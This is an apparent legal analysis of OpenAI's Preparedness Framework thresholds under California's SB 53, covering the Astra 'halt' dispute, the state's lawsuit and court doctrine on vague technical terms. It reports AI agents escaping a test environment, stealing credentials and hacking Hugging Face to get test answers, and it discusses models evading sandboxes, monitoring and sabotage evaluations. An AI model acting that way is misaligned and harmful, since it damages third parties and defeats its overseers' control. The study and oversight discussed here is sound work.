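OpenAI lists its thresholds in a table with a row for each capability level. The row for High capability in cybersecurity reads roughly as follows.

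| Capability | Risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Attackers could automate existing kinds of attack and carry out more of them. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk | Security controls at the High standard; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment; work on better cyberdefense |

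The condition about autonomy is in the table's middle column, and the duty is in the right-hand column. The Midas Project read the right-hand column on its own, so that any High model in large-scale internal use needs misalignment safeguards. OpenAI read the duty as subject to the autonomy condition. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. Its "intended meaning" was that a model needs these safeguards only if it has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.

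A second table defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to realize a High threat such as a cyberattack. Beside the definition, OpenAI lists its response, which is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities "in any of the Tracked Categories".

### Whether the condition carries across

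The layout gives OpenAI a respectable argument. The right-hand column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard presumably addresses a risk in the column beside it. Misuse safeguards address the risk that criminals will use the model, and misalignment safeguards address the risk that the model will escape its controls, which OpenAI described as arising together with long-range autonomy. The body of the framework supports this pairing, because OpenAI selects safeguards by first identifying the "plausible ways" a harm could occur in a particular deployment. If a model can't act for long on its own, there may be no plausible way for misalignment to cause harm. An expert could help OpenAI by explaining why safety researchers worry more about a misaligned model once it can work unsupervised for days.

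But OpenAI put conditions in the right-hand column when it wanted them there. It limited the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. Since it was already limiting the misalignment safeguards by scale, it could easily have limited them by autonomy too.

An appendix is stronger evidence against OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims that OpenAI could make to show that it has sufficiently minimized the risk from a misaligned model. One is that the model can't act autonomously, and the evidence OpenAI suggests for it is an evaluation of long-range autonomy. That makes sense if every High model in large-scale internal use needs a case against misalignment, because OpenAI could make that case by showing that a model can't act autonomously. On OpenAI's reading, the duty arises only for models that do have long-range autonomy, so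 OpenAI could never make this claim about a model the duty covers. Courts prefer readings that give effect to each part of a document. OpenAI would answer correctly that the appendix is expressly illustrative, but it would still be odd to include an example that could never apply.

The table that defines long-range autonomy helps either side less. Read literally, the response it lists covers any High model. But that response appears in the row about long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", and OpenAI added that it would decide on safeguards for internal deployment as the category matured. A judge could fairly conclude that OpenAI had not yet settled the matter when it wrote the table.

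The Midas Project's reading seems the better one, mainly because of the appendix. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went further and wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". That probably overstates it, given the argument from the layout, but a court could find the text ambiguous and still rule against OpenAI. It would give little weight to the company's account of what it meant, because OpenAI had not disclosed that intention before the release. It would give more weight to OpenAI's admission that the wording "could give the impression" of a wider duty, if the test is what an informed outsider would understand. Contra proferentem would also count against OpenAI, if it applies under SB 53 at all.

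OpenAI might also argue that the note in the system card amended the framework, but an amendment would help only from February 5. The duty applies to internal use, and the card says OpenAI had already deployed GPT-5.3-Codex internally. A material change would also have triggered SB 53's 30-day publication rule. OpenAI, however, said the note stated what it had always meant, and that it would make this more explicit in future versions.

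### What GPT-5.3-Codex could do on its own

The choice of reading largely determines which side has to show what. Under OpenAI's reading, a claimant must prove that the model had long-range autonomy, while under the Midas Project's, OpenAI had to show, before any large-scale internal use, that it had sufficiently minimized the risk.

OpenAI's report contains evidence that a claimant could use. The model solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and the company described the results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing center saw the model keep making progress on difficult problems over tens of hours. According to Nolan, the Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

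The report also contains good evidence for OpenAI. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the score of 12 is little evidence of reliability. The model failed the scenario in which it had to evade active defenses. It also solved none of the challenges set by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, which required it to plan and carry out multistage attacks under realistic constraints. Long-range autonomy means being able to complete an attack alone, so this result is closely relevant. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy evaluations had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. A claimant who had to prove that the model had long-range autonomy would probably lose.

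OpenAI would have more trouble if it had to justify itself. It acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. It also said that its monitoring of internal models, which reviewed their work after the fact, would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that the model had become much better at sabotage when instructed to attempt it, and warned that this might "reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". The claim that a model can't act autonomously is such an argument. OpenAI could fall back on another claim from its appendix, because its monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave, but it would need records showing that it had made this case at the time.

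Even on the Midas Project's reading, the claimant has to show that the model was High and that its internal deployment was large-scale. OpenAI said that passing all three of its cyber benchmarks was necessary but not sufficient for High, and that it was treating the model as High because it could not rule out that it was. The announcement is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's uncertainty than of the model's capability. OpenAI also reported that its monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, but it gave no figure for that use, and the framework doesn't define "large-scale". A court could order the company to produce usage records, but it would still have to decide whether, say, 500 engineers using the model every day counted as large-scale deployment.

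A claim about misleading statements might be easier. OpenAI wrote that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards". If those included misalignment safeguards, the sentence was wrong, whether or not the model was High. OpenAI would point out that a note in the same document explained its narrower reading, which would have corrected the mistake for readers who reached it. It would also rely on SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith.

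The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling on the dispute has followed.

### The Critical threshold after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California's later complaint said about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

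The intrusion raised the question of whether OpenAI had already built a model at its Critical threshold, where the framework's duties begin during development. OpenAI's post *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) answered that the company had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High. A model reaches each threshold by meeting either of two criteria.

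| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Automates the work for "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Without human help, develops working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Carrying out attacks | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Devises and carries out whole attacks, by novel strategies, on "hardened targets", given only a high-level goal |

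Security specialists commonly rate flaws on a scale from low to critical. Read literally, "of all severity levels" would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws in everything it attacked, which OpenAI is very unlikely to have intended. The sensible reading is that the model's ability must extend to the top of the scale. It is less clear whether the model must achieve this in each of the "many" systems or only across them as a group. OpenAI's description of the risk refers to exploits "for all software", which supports a demanding reading.

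"Critical systems" might mean hospitals and power grids, or it might mean widely used software such as operating systems. OpenAI's examples of what an attacker could hit are military systems, industrial systems and its own infrastructure. These favor the first meaning, though a flaw in an operating system could let an attacker into any of them. OpenAI also gives no number for "many". A court could easily hold that two systems are not many and that 50 are, but for a number such as eight it would need expert evidence about how much the systems differ.

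One intrusion could not prove that a model had this ability. OpenAI said its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Exploiting one such flaw at one company falls well short of doing so across many systems and at every level of severity.

The alternative after "OR" fits the intrusion much better because it doesn't mention severity, numbers of systems or critical infrastructure. OpenAI gives attacks "involving novel zero-days" as an example of a novel operation, so the unknown vulnerability helps a claimant show that the strategy was novel. Nobody seems to have directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, which suggests that they needed only a general goal. OpenAI could answer that the agents' test instructions may have supplied much of the method, and that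 stealing credentials is an old technique. It might also say that the work of 700 agents doesn't show what one model can do. That last argument is weak, because the framework measures what an attacker could get out of a model using the best available supporting software, which presumably includes software for running many copies at once.

Most of the argument would be about "hardened". OpenAI used "reasonably hardened" for High and "hardened" alone for Critical, so a Critical target must be better defended. OpenAI had also explained the term in February, five months before the intrusion, when it wrote that its simulated networks did not yet represent a hardened target, which would have defenses and monitoring that might disrupt an attack in progress. That explanation is good evidence of meaning because OpenAI wrote it before anyone was arguing about Hugging Face. A claimant would then need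 evidence of Hugging Face's defenses and of whether the agents overcame them or simply found a gap.

The state would have trouble arguing this point because the California Attorney General's complaint describes OpenAI's test environment as "flawed and exploitable". That description supports an allegation of carelessness, but it makes the escape from the environment poor evidence that the models could defeat a hardened target. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which is far below either framework's figures for severe harm. This wouldn't help OpenAI much, because the threshold concerns what a model can do rather than what it has done.

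OpenAI's treatment of its next model may be the best guide to the threshold. In the August 7 post, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the intrusion. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it now believed that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It explained that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

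The explanation leaves out "all severity levels" and doesn't require the systems to be critical. It also seems to tolerate some human involvement, where the framework allows none. OpenAI wrote it for general readers, so a court shouldn't treat it as a new definition. Still, the company was applying the threshold to its own flagship product at some commercial cost, so it had no obvious reason to read the words too broadly. If OpenAI later denied that another model was Critical because the model had missed some minor class of flaw, the opposing party would cite this post first.

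### "Halt further development"

The framework's only safeguards instruction for a Critical model in cybersecurity is that OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and standards for security controls "that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra in August. In its August 7 post, it said it was pausing the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The other steps were meant to ensure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". Monitoring would cover the model's training as well as its evaluation, which also suggests that training would continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow down development until it had the right safeguards in place, as its framework required, but the word used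 in the framework is "halt".

OpenAI's simplest defense is that the instruction did not yet apply. It covers models that have reached Critical, and on August 7 the company knew only that Astra might have. Elsewhere, the framework requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but that passage doesn't mention a halt. This difference in wording supports OpenAI.

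The September finding weakens this defense. A model can have a capability before its developer is sure of it, and OpenAI attributed its change of mind to more evidence and additional evaluations. If Astra was much the same model in both months, it had probably reached Critical by August 7. OpenAI could reply that a model reaches a threshold only when the company determines that it has, since the framework calls that determination a matter of holistic judgment. But the rule on safeguards refers to systems that "reach Critical capability", which sounds like a fact about the system. If Astra instead crossed the threshold during further training in August, the instruction applied from that point, and OpenAI would have to show that it had satisfied the condition for continuing by then.

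That condition, "until we have specified safeguards", is grammatically ambiguous. If "have specified" is the verb, OpenAI could resume work as soon as it had written the safeguards down. If "specified" describes the safeguards, OpenAI had to have them in place before resuming. The first reading is more natural. It also fits the wording of the cybersecurity row, which refers to "security controls standards", while the rows for biology and self-improvement refer to the controls themselves. The extra word may be only an editing slip. Axios described the requirement in the second way, perhaps because a rule that a company can satisfy by writing a document seems to offer little protection against a dangerous model. But the framework separately requires a Critical system to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development.

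On the more natural reading, OpenAI's best argument is that it had specified its standards by August 7. The post lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights, additional monitoring, and sandboxed execution. OpenAI would say that these safeguards were the Critical standard, that it paused whatever fell short of them, and that its commitment required nothing more.

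A claimant would compare that list with the framework's provisions for High, where security controls alone take up about a page and a half of an appendix, including requirements for staffing, access reviews and independent audits. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, which suggests that it planned to set out the Critical standard in the same way. Five headings in a blog post, introduced by the words "we are implementing", look more like a plan than a specification. The timing is also awkward for OpenAI, which said it had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out Critical. OpenAI might answer these points with a fuller internal document, since the framework doesn't commit it to publishing the specification. The case could then depend on the date of that document.

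The parties would also dispute what counts as "further development". The term most naturally means work that makes the model more capable, and further training for that purpose would count under almost any reading. It can't sensibly cover every activity involving the model, because OpenAI needs to test a model to work out what safeguards it requires. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is a harder case, but a court that looked at the purpose of the rule would probably allow it. OpenAI's records would show which kinds of training continued during August.

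If Astra was already Critical on August 7 and OpenAI had no written standard beyond the published list, the claimant has the better case. If OpenAI can produce a detailed standard from that week, it probably complied. Releasing the model later would not in itself be a breach, because the framework permits release once the safeguards are sufficient. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI planned to restrict those tools and that its safeguards might sometimes stop legitimate work.

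This analysis assumes that the claimant can rely on the *Preparedness Framework*. By August, OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 was the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the instruction to halt is in the *Preparedness Framework*. The attorney general could argue that the statutory framework includes both documents, but that argument is weaker here than for deployment governance, because the appendix OpenAI refers readers to doesn't contain the instruction. The state could avoid the problem by alleging that OpenAI misled the public when it presented its August measures as what the *Preparedness Framework* called for. OpenAI could then invoke the good-faith exemption, and the ambiguity of "have specified" would make it easier to defend its reading as reasonable.

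### The revision OpenAI promised

In February, OpenAI said it would clarify in future versions of the *Preparedness Framework* what it meant about long-range autonomy. It does not appear to have published a new version as of early December 2026. The August post repeats the Critical threshold from version 2 almost word for word, and neither it nor the September post mentions a revision. The disputed wording therefore seems unchanged since April 2025, with "in conjunction with" in the risk column and "halt further development" in the safeguards column.

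OpenAI has not necessarily broken a promise. It committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and "potentially" updating it, and said only that it expected to revise the text before a model reached Critical. But the delay makes its position in the February dispute harder to defend with each new model. A company that discovers an ambiguity can reasonably ask for time to fix it, but after ten months a court might be less willing to excuse readers' confusion as a drafting accident. It could expect OpenAI either to have corrected the table or to accept the table's apparent meaning.

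A revision would not settle the old disputes, since a court would still apply the text in force in February or August. If OpenAI now moved the autonomy condition into the safeguards column, it would call the change a clarification, and a claimant would call it proof that the condition had not been there before. Neither inference is very strong, because companies accused of a breach rewrite clear sentences as well as unclear ones.

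### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on September 30, Xinhua reported. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances, but not SB 53. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also describes the case as one of unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is seeking the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, rather than SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because California courts let a plaintiff use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition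 Law. Press accounts of the complaint do not report that the state has done so here. Pho reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident, which may help explain why Bonta relied on older laws.

The nuisance claim depends little on the framework's wording because it concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing allegedly created for other people's computers. The wording matters more to the unfair competition claim. In the opening paragraphs, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it tested its models under constant oversight and in secure environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Those paragraphs don't mention the *Preparedness Framework* or its thresholds. The state therefore doesn't need a ruling on the meaning of Critical to win, and may prefer not to ask for one.

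If the state does turn to the framework, it will find firmer language than anything in the February dispute. For High models, OpenAI wrote that it "will require" security practices including continuous monitoring of security logs, so that "24x7 on-call staff" can respond rapidly to incidents. That duty has no condition about autonomy, and another passage applies security controls to High models while OpenAI is still developing them. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI could answer that the passage is mainly about protecting models from theft, that it appears in an appendix of illustrations, and that one missed intrusion doesn't show that nobody was monitoring. SolarWinds made a similar argument about isolated lapses. The state would reply that "will require" expresses an obligation, even in an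 appendix of illustrations.

The misalignment safeguards could also matter. OpenAI's narrower reading would help it much less for July than for February, because agents that sustained an attack for two and a half days without human direction nearly meet the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, which gives a cyberattack as its example. OpenAI would do better to argue that an evaluation is not a "large-scale internal deployment". Testing a model and deploying it are different activities in ordinary technical usage, although the state could argue that running several hundred agents with a route to the internet was more than a test.

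The framework helps OpenAI in one respect. The state alleges that the company deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it experiments with its models. OpenAI's practice of testing versions that almost never refuse a request has been public since April 2025, so it is hard to call that practice concealed. But the published practice covers only refusals. Isolation of the test environment is a separate safeguard, and if anything it needs to be stronger when a model almost never refuses.

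Some of the dispute is about disclosure rather than interpretation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, while Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for each of two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each customer OpenAI misled as a violation, they could be far higher. The state also wants restitution, the surrender of profits and an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, and the order might well matter more to the company than the penalties.

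OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The complaint, however, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Pusateri's reply doesn't address what OpenAI's policies required.

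In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also from November, four other plaintiffs, all nonprofits, make claims under the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property.

The state's case has just begun. On November 23, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta had accused the company in his weekly newsletter of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. No ruling had been reported by early December. In its first substantial response in court, OpenAI will probably argue that the complaint, even if true, doesn't amount to a violation. The judge may then have to decide whether the alleged assurances about oversight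 and secure testing were definite enough to be false.

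## Whether a technical term can be too unclear for a court to apply

Besides disputing whether a particular assurance was definite enough, developers could argue more broadly that judges should not apply terms such as "High" and "sufficiently minimize" because they belong to a young science. If that were right, a company could publish almost any safety pledge without legal risk as long as the wording was technical enough.

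The argument combines four objections that courts treat separately.

| Objection | What the court asks | What happens if the objection succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The question is nonjusticiable | May courts decide this kind of question at all? | The case ends, however good the evidence |
| The promise is indefinite | Do the words show what would count as a breach? | Nobody can enforce the promise |
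| The statement is puffery | Would a reasonable reader take it as a factual claim? | The claim for misleading statements fails |
| The claimant lacks proof | Does the evidence show a breach? | This claimant loses, but one with better evidence could win |

Puffery is the legal name for a boast too vague to mislead anyone. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a federal appeals court treated the grass seed slogan "Less is More" as puffery, but not "50% Less Mowing", which a test could disprove. In the SolarWinds case, Judge Engelmayer similarly dismissed the claims about general praise of the company's security in press releases and podcasts, but kept the ones about passwords and access controls. Technical wording usually makes a statement more specific, so it weakens a puffery defense. A developer would struggle to argue both that ASL-3 is an engineering term beyond a judge's understanding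 and that nobody would take "this model has ASL-3 protections" as a statement of fact.

The rule against indefiniteness applies mainly to contracts. Under the Restatement, a promise is definite enough if it gives a court a basis for deciding whether someone broke it and what remedy to grant. In *Ladas v. California State Automobile Association* (1993), sales agents claimed that their employer had promised to match the industry's pay. A California appeal court found at most a promise to consider what other companies paid, which was too amorphous to enforce. A developer that promises only to "consider" pausing its work could rely on that decision. But "consider" is not a technical term, and most promises that fail for indefiniteness also fail because their everyday language is vague.

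### Kosher meat and religious doctrine

Courts refuse to decide some questions even when the evidence is excellent. In the United States, the clearest examples concern religion. Disputes over kosher food are useful here because "kosher" is a specialised label with elaborate rules, and people who know the rules disagree about them.

New York once made it a crime to fraudulently sell food as kosher, which it defined by "orthodox Hebrew religious requirements". Inspectors repeatedly cited a butcher shop in Commack, on Long Island, whose supervising rabbi belonged to the Conservative branch of Judaism. In 1987 a state laboratory compared the salt on the outside of a steak with the salt inside and concluded that the shop had not salted the meat properly. The next year inspectors quarantined some lamb tongues because, in the state's view, soaking them in salt water had made them permanently non-kosher.

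In *Commack Self-Service Kosher Meats, Inc. v. Weiss* (2002), the Second Circuit struck down the parts of the law that depended on the Orthodox definition. It held that New York had violated the First Amendment because the state had sided with one branch of Judaism, had to take an official position on religious doctrine to enforce the law, and had shared public authority with people it apparently chose on religious grounds.

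That reasoning did not depend on the difficulty of the subject. The judges noted that rabbis disagree about swordfish, sturgeon and cheese, which mattered because a government may not take sides in a religious disagreement. The shop's owners also argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague, but neither the trial judge nor the appeals court decided that claim. The Second Circuit pointed out that New York could still use its general ban on misbranded food against a seller who stated a kosher standard on the label and did not meet it. Enforcing a developer's framework is much the same, since the company states a standard and the state checks whether the company met it.

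New York replaced the law in 2004. A shop that prepares kosher food must now post a form stating who certifies the food, how often that person visits, and whether the shop uses separate ovens and sinks. Inspectors may check whether the form is accurate but may not decide whether the food is kosher. The Second Circuit upheld the new law in *Commack Self-Service Kosher Meats, Inc. v. Hooker* (2012), rejecting the argument that it was too vague.

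In *Hygrade Provision Co. v. Sherman* (1925), meat dealers argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that nobody could be certain what was kosher, so they could not safely label anything. The Court held that the statute punished only intentional fraud, so a dealer who used honest judgment did not violate it. It also found that people in the trade could apply the word correctly "at least as a general thing", and that occasional hard cases do not make a law invalid. The point about hard cases would help an attorney general enforcing a capability threshold, but the point about honest judgment would not, because SB 53's duty to comply with a framework does not require bad intent.

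Two judges in *Wallace v. ConAgra* refused to decide what "kosher" meant, which at first seems to be stronger support for the developers. Buyers of Hebrew National hot dogs sued over the label "100% kosher". They had not bought the hot dogs for religious reasons but said they had paid extra for quality. They alleged that a quota of about 70 percent, rather than the rules of slaughter, determined how much meat got the label. A federal trial judge dismissed the case in January 2013 because the definition of the word was "intrinsically religious", according to *Hebrew National Kosher Meat Products*, a timeline by the consumer group Truth in Advertising.

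The Eighth Circuit's *Wallace v. ConAgra Foods, Inc* (2014) set that judgment aside and avoided the religious question. It held that the buyers could not sue in federal court because they had no way to show that their packages were not kosher. Even if only half of the cattle met the rules, five of every seven animals with the label would have been kosher (50 ÷ 70). The case went back to a Minnesota state court, which dismissed it that October as a "purely religious question" (Perkins Coie's *Court rules that 'Kosher' suit poses religious question; dismisses with prejudice* (2014)). The buyers' argument that the standards of kosher slaughter were objective failed because a judge would still have had to overrule rabbis.

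No similar rule stops a judge from overruling engineers. The closest scientific counterpart is *ONY*, the case about the drug for premature babies, in which the court would not treat a contested conclusion in a journal as false advertising. But that ruling was about what counts as a false statement, and courts still regularly decide scientific questions in other cases.

A developer looking for a secular version of the argument would cite *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). The US Supreme Court held, 5–4, that federal courts cannot decide whether a state has drawn its election districts with too much partisan bias, because judges have no manageable standard for how much is too much. *Rucho* is a weak precedent for the developer, although how much risk is acceptable sounds like a similar question. The claims in *Rucho* rested on broad phrases in the Constitution, and judges would have been supervising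 elected legislatures. The Court added that state statutes and constitutions could supply standards for state courts to apply. SB 53 is a state statute, the attorney general would probably enforce it in a state court, and the defendant wrote the document that contains the standard. The reasoning in *Rucho* still shows why "acceptable" is more open to this argument than "novice".

### Three meanings of "molecular weight"

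The best evidence that a technical term can be too unclear for a court to apply comes from patent law. Teva held patents on a method of making the drug Copaxone, and one claim covered a product with a molecular weight of about 5 to 9 kilodaltons. The product is a mixture of molecules of different sizes, and chemists can state the molecular weight of such a mixture in three ways: the weight at the peak of the distribution (roughly the most common weight), the ordinary average, or an average in which heavier molecules count for more.

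The choice can decide whether a product infringes. Suppose a sample contains 25 molecules, of which 20 weigh 3 kilodaltons each, four weigh 10 each and one weighs 40.

| Measure | Calculation | Result (kilodaltons) | Between 5 and 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | Most common weight | 3 | No |
| Number average | 140 ÷ 25 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Weight average | (20 × 3² + 4 × 10² + 1 × 40²) ÷ 140 | 15.6 | No |

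Teva's patent did not specify a measure. A trial judge heard the experts and decided that a chemist would infer the peak, mainly because the laboratory method described in the patent gives that figure without further calculation. The case later reached the Supreme Court, which ruled on how far appeal judges must respect such findings and returned it to the Federal Circuit. In *Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc. v. Sandoz, Inc* (2015), two of the three Federal Circuit judges held the claim invalid. They accepted the trial judge's findings about the chemistry but thought these did not settle which measure the term referred to. Patent examiners had twice objected to the same term in Teva's related applications, and Teva had answered one objection by choosing the weight average and the other by choosing the peak.

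The majority held that the exact-sounding phrase failed a test the Supreme Court had announced a year earlier in *Nautilus v. Biosig*. Under that test, a patent claim is invalid if skilled people who read it with the rest of the patent and its Patent Office record cannot tell "with reasonable certainty" what the invention covers. The test allows some uncertainty, because language is never exact. *Nautilus* concerned a heart-rate monitor whose electrodes stood in a "spaced relationship". When that case returned to the Federal Circuit, the judges found this looser phrase definite enough, because the rest of the patent showed skilled readers roughly how far apart the electrodes could be.

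*Teva* shows that a court can understand a technical term and still find that the document does not make clear which of the term's meanings applies. Judge Mayer dissented. In his view, the trial judge had found as a fact that a chemist would ignore Teva's first answer to the examiners because it rested on an obvious scientific mistake, and the majority had no good reason to disregard that finding.

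The result would be hard to apply to a safety framework. Invalidating an unclear patent penalises the company that wrote it, which loses its monopoly, but refusing to enforce an unclear safety pledge would reward the drafter. A court faced with two plausible measures would more likely choose one than excuse the company from both. To choose, it would use the company's past tests and perhaps the rule that ambiguous terms are read against their drafter. Even if a court found that a threshold meant nothing, the developer would probably be in breach of SB 53's duty to describe its thresholds.

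### An order to be reasonable

LabMD was a medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music, on its billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 9,300 people. The FTC decided that LabMD's failure to take reasonable security measures was an unfair practice. It ordered LabMD to maintain, for at least 20 years, a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

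The Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). Judge Tjoflat imagined the FTC trying to enforce it by claiming that LabMD's program lacked some measure, x. LabMD would call an expert to testify that a reasonable program does not need x, and the FTC would call an equally qualified expert to testify that it does. The judge could not tell from the order which expert was right, so the FTC could not prove a violation by the clear and convincing evidence that contempt of court requires. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could return to demand y and then z, and the judge would end up managing the company's computer systems.

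The same argument could easily arise over AI safeguards. Because "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify any filters, one expert might testify that a High model needs a second layer of filters on its answers, and another that one layer is enough.

But the ruling covers less than developers might hope. The Eleventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's careless security was unlawful, and objected only to the order about its future conduct. The judges insisted on precision because breaking such an order could have cost LabMD up to $41,484 a day. They described an order that would probably have been enforceable, one requiring LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorized programs. The decision still mattered in practice because, as Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) noted, most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements had similar wording.

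Parts of the opinion could also matter to a claim for penalties over past conduct. Tjoflat cited the constitutional principle that people must have fair notice of what the law may punish, which also applies to civil penalties. A developer facing $1 million per violation would argue that "sufficiently minimize" did not give it fair notice. That argument is awkward because the developer wrote the phrase itself. It is stronger if the violation was borderline, and a court could respond by setting a low penalty.

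### Putting a figure on "reasonable"

Courts have enforced pledges at least as vague as the developers', including some by technology companies. Phones and games consoles, for example, depend on shared standards for Wi-Fi and video. A company whose patents cover part of a standard usually promises the body that sets it to license them on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" (RAND) terms, to which the European version usually adds "fair". The pledge normally contains no price or formula for calculating one.

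Motorola had made such pledges for patents on Wi-Fi and on H.264, a video compression standard. In 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25 percent of the price of each finished product, and Microsoft sued for breach of contract. Microsoft was not a party to the pledges, but the trial court let it enforce them because it was one of the companies they were meant to benefit, as Mondaq's *What Is a RAND Licensing Rate* explains.

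Judge James Robart concluded that a jury could not decide whether Motorola had broken its pledge until someone had decided what the pledge meant, according to the National Law Review. He held a trial without a jury and worked out what Motorola and Microsoft would have agreed to in a hypothetical negotiation, given how much the patents contributed to the standards and to Microsoft's products. For comparison, he used the rates charged by patent pools, in which many owners license their patents together. He set the rate for the video patents at 0.555 cents per unit, the Essential Patent Blog reported. Motorola's demand would have come to $11.25 on a $500 computer, about 2,000 times as much.

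Robart also set a range around each rate. A jury then found that Motorola had broken its duty of good faith under the pledges and awarded Microsoft $14.52 million. Of that, $11.49 million covered the cost of moving a distribution center out of Germany, where Motorola was seeking an injunction, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Provides Guidance on RAND Licensing Obligations*. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the result in 2015 in *Microsoft Corp. v. Motorola, Inc.*

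English judges went further in *Unwired Planet v. Huawei*. The trial judge set the terms of a worldwide license, including the royalty rates, and Huawei had to accept them or stop selling infringing products in the United Kingdom. The UK Supreme Court upheld that approach in 2020, rejecting Huawei's argument that an English court had no authority to set royalties on foreign patents. The court did not find "fair" and "reasonable" too vague to apply.

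Patent licenses have prices, so Robart could look at what other companies paid. A court in a dispute over AI safeguards would have less to compare, because no market sets a price for the risk that a model will help someone make a pathogen, and only a few developers have made comparable decisions. The idea of a range is still useful, because a court that finds a demand 2,000 times too high does not need to know exactly where the reasonable range ends. Similarly, a judge could find that a developer had not sufficiently minimized a risk without deciding the minimum that would have been enough, provided that its safeguards were far below anything a careful developer could defend.

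### Scientific research without a definition of science

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between countries, had to interpret "scientific research", an even harder term than "reasonable". The 1946 whaling treaty lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan relied on this exception for its JARPA II program, which planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia argued that the program was actually commercial whaling.

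An expert for Australia proposed four criteria for scientific research. The judges declined to adopt them and said they did not need a general definition. They found that JARPA II could broadly be called scientific research, then asked whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. By twelve votes to four, they found that the evidence did not show that the design and implementation were reasonable.

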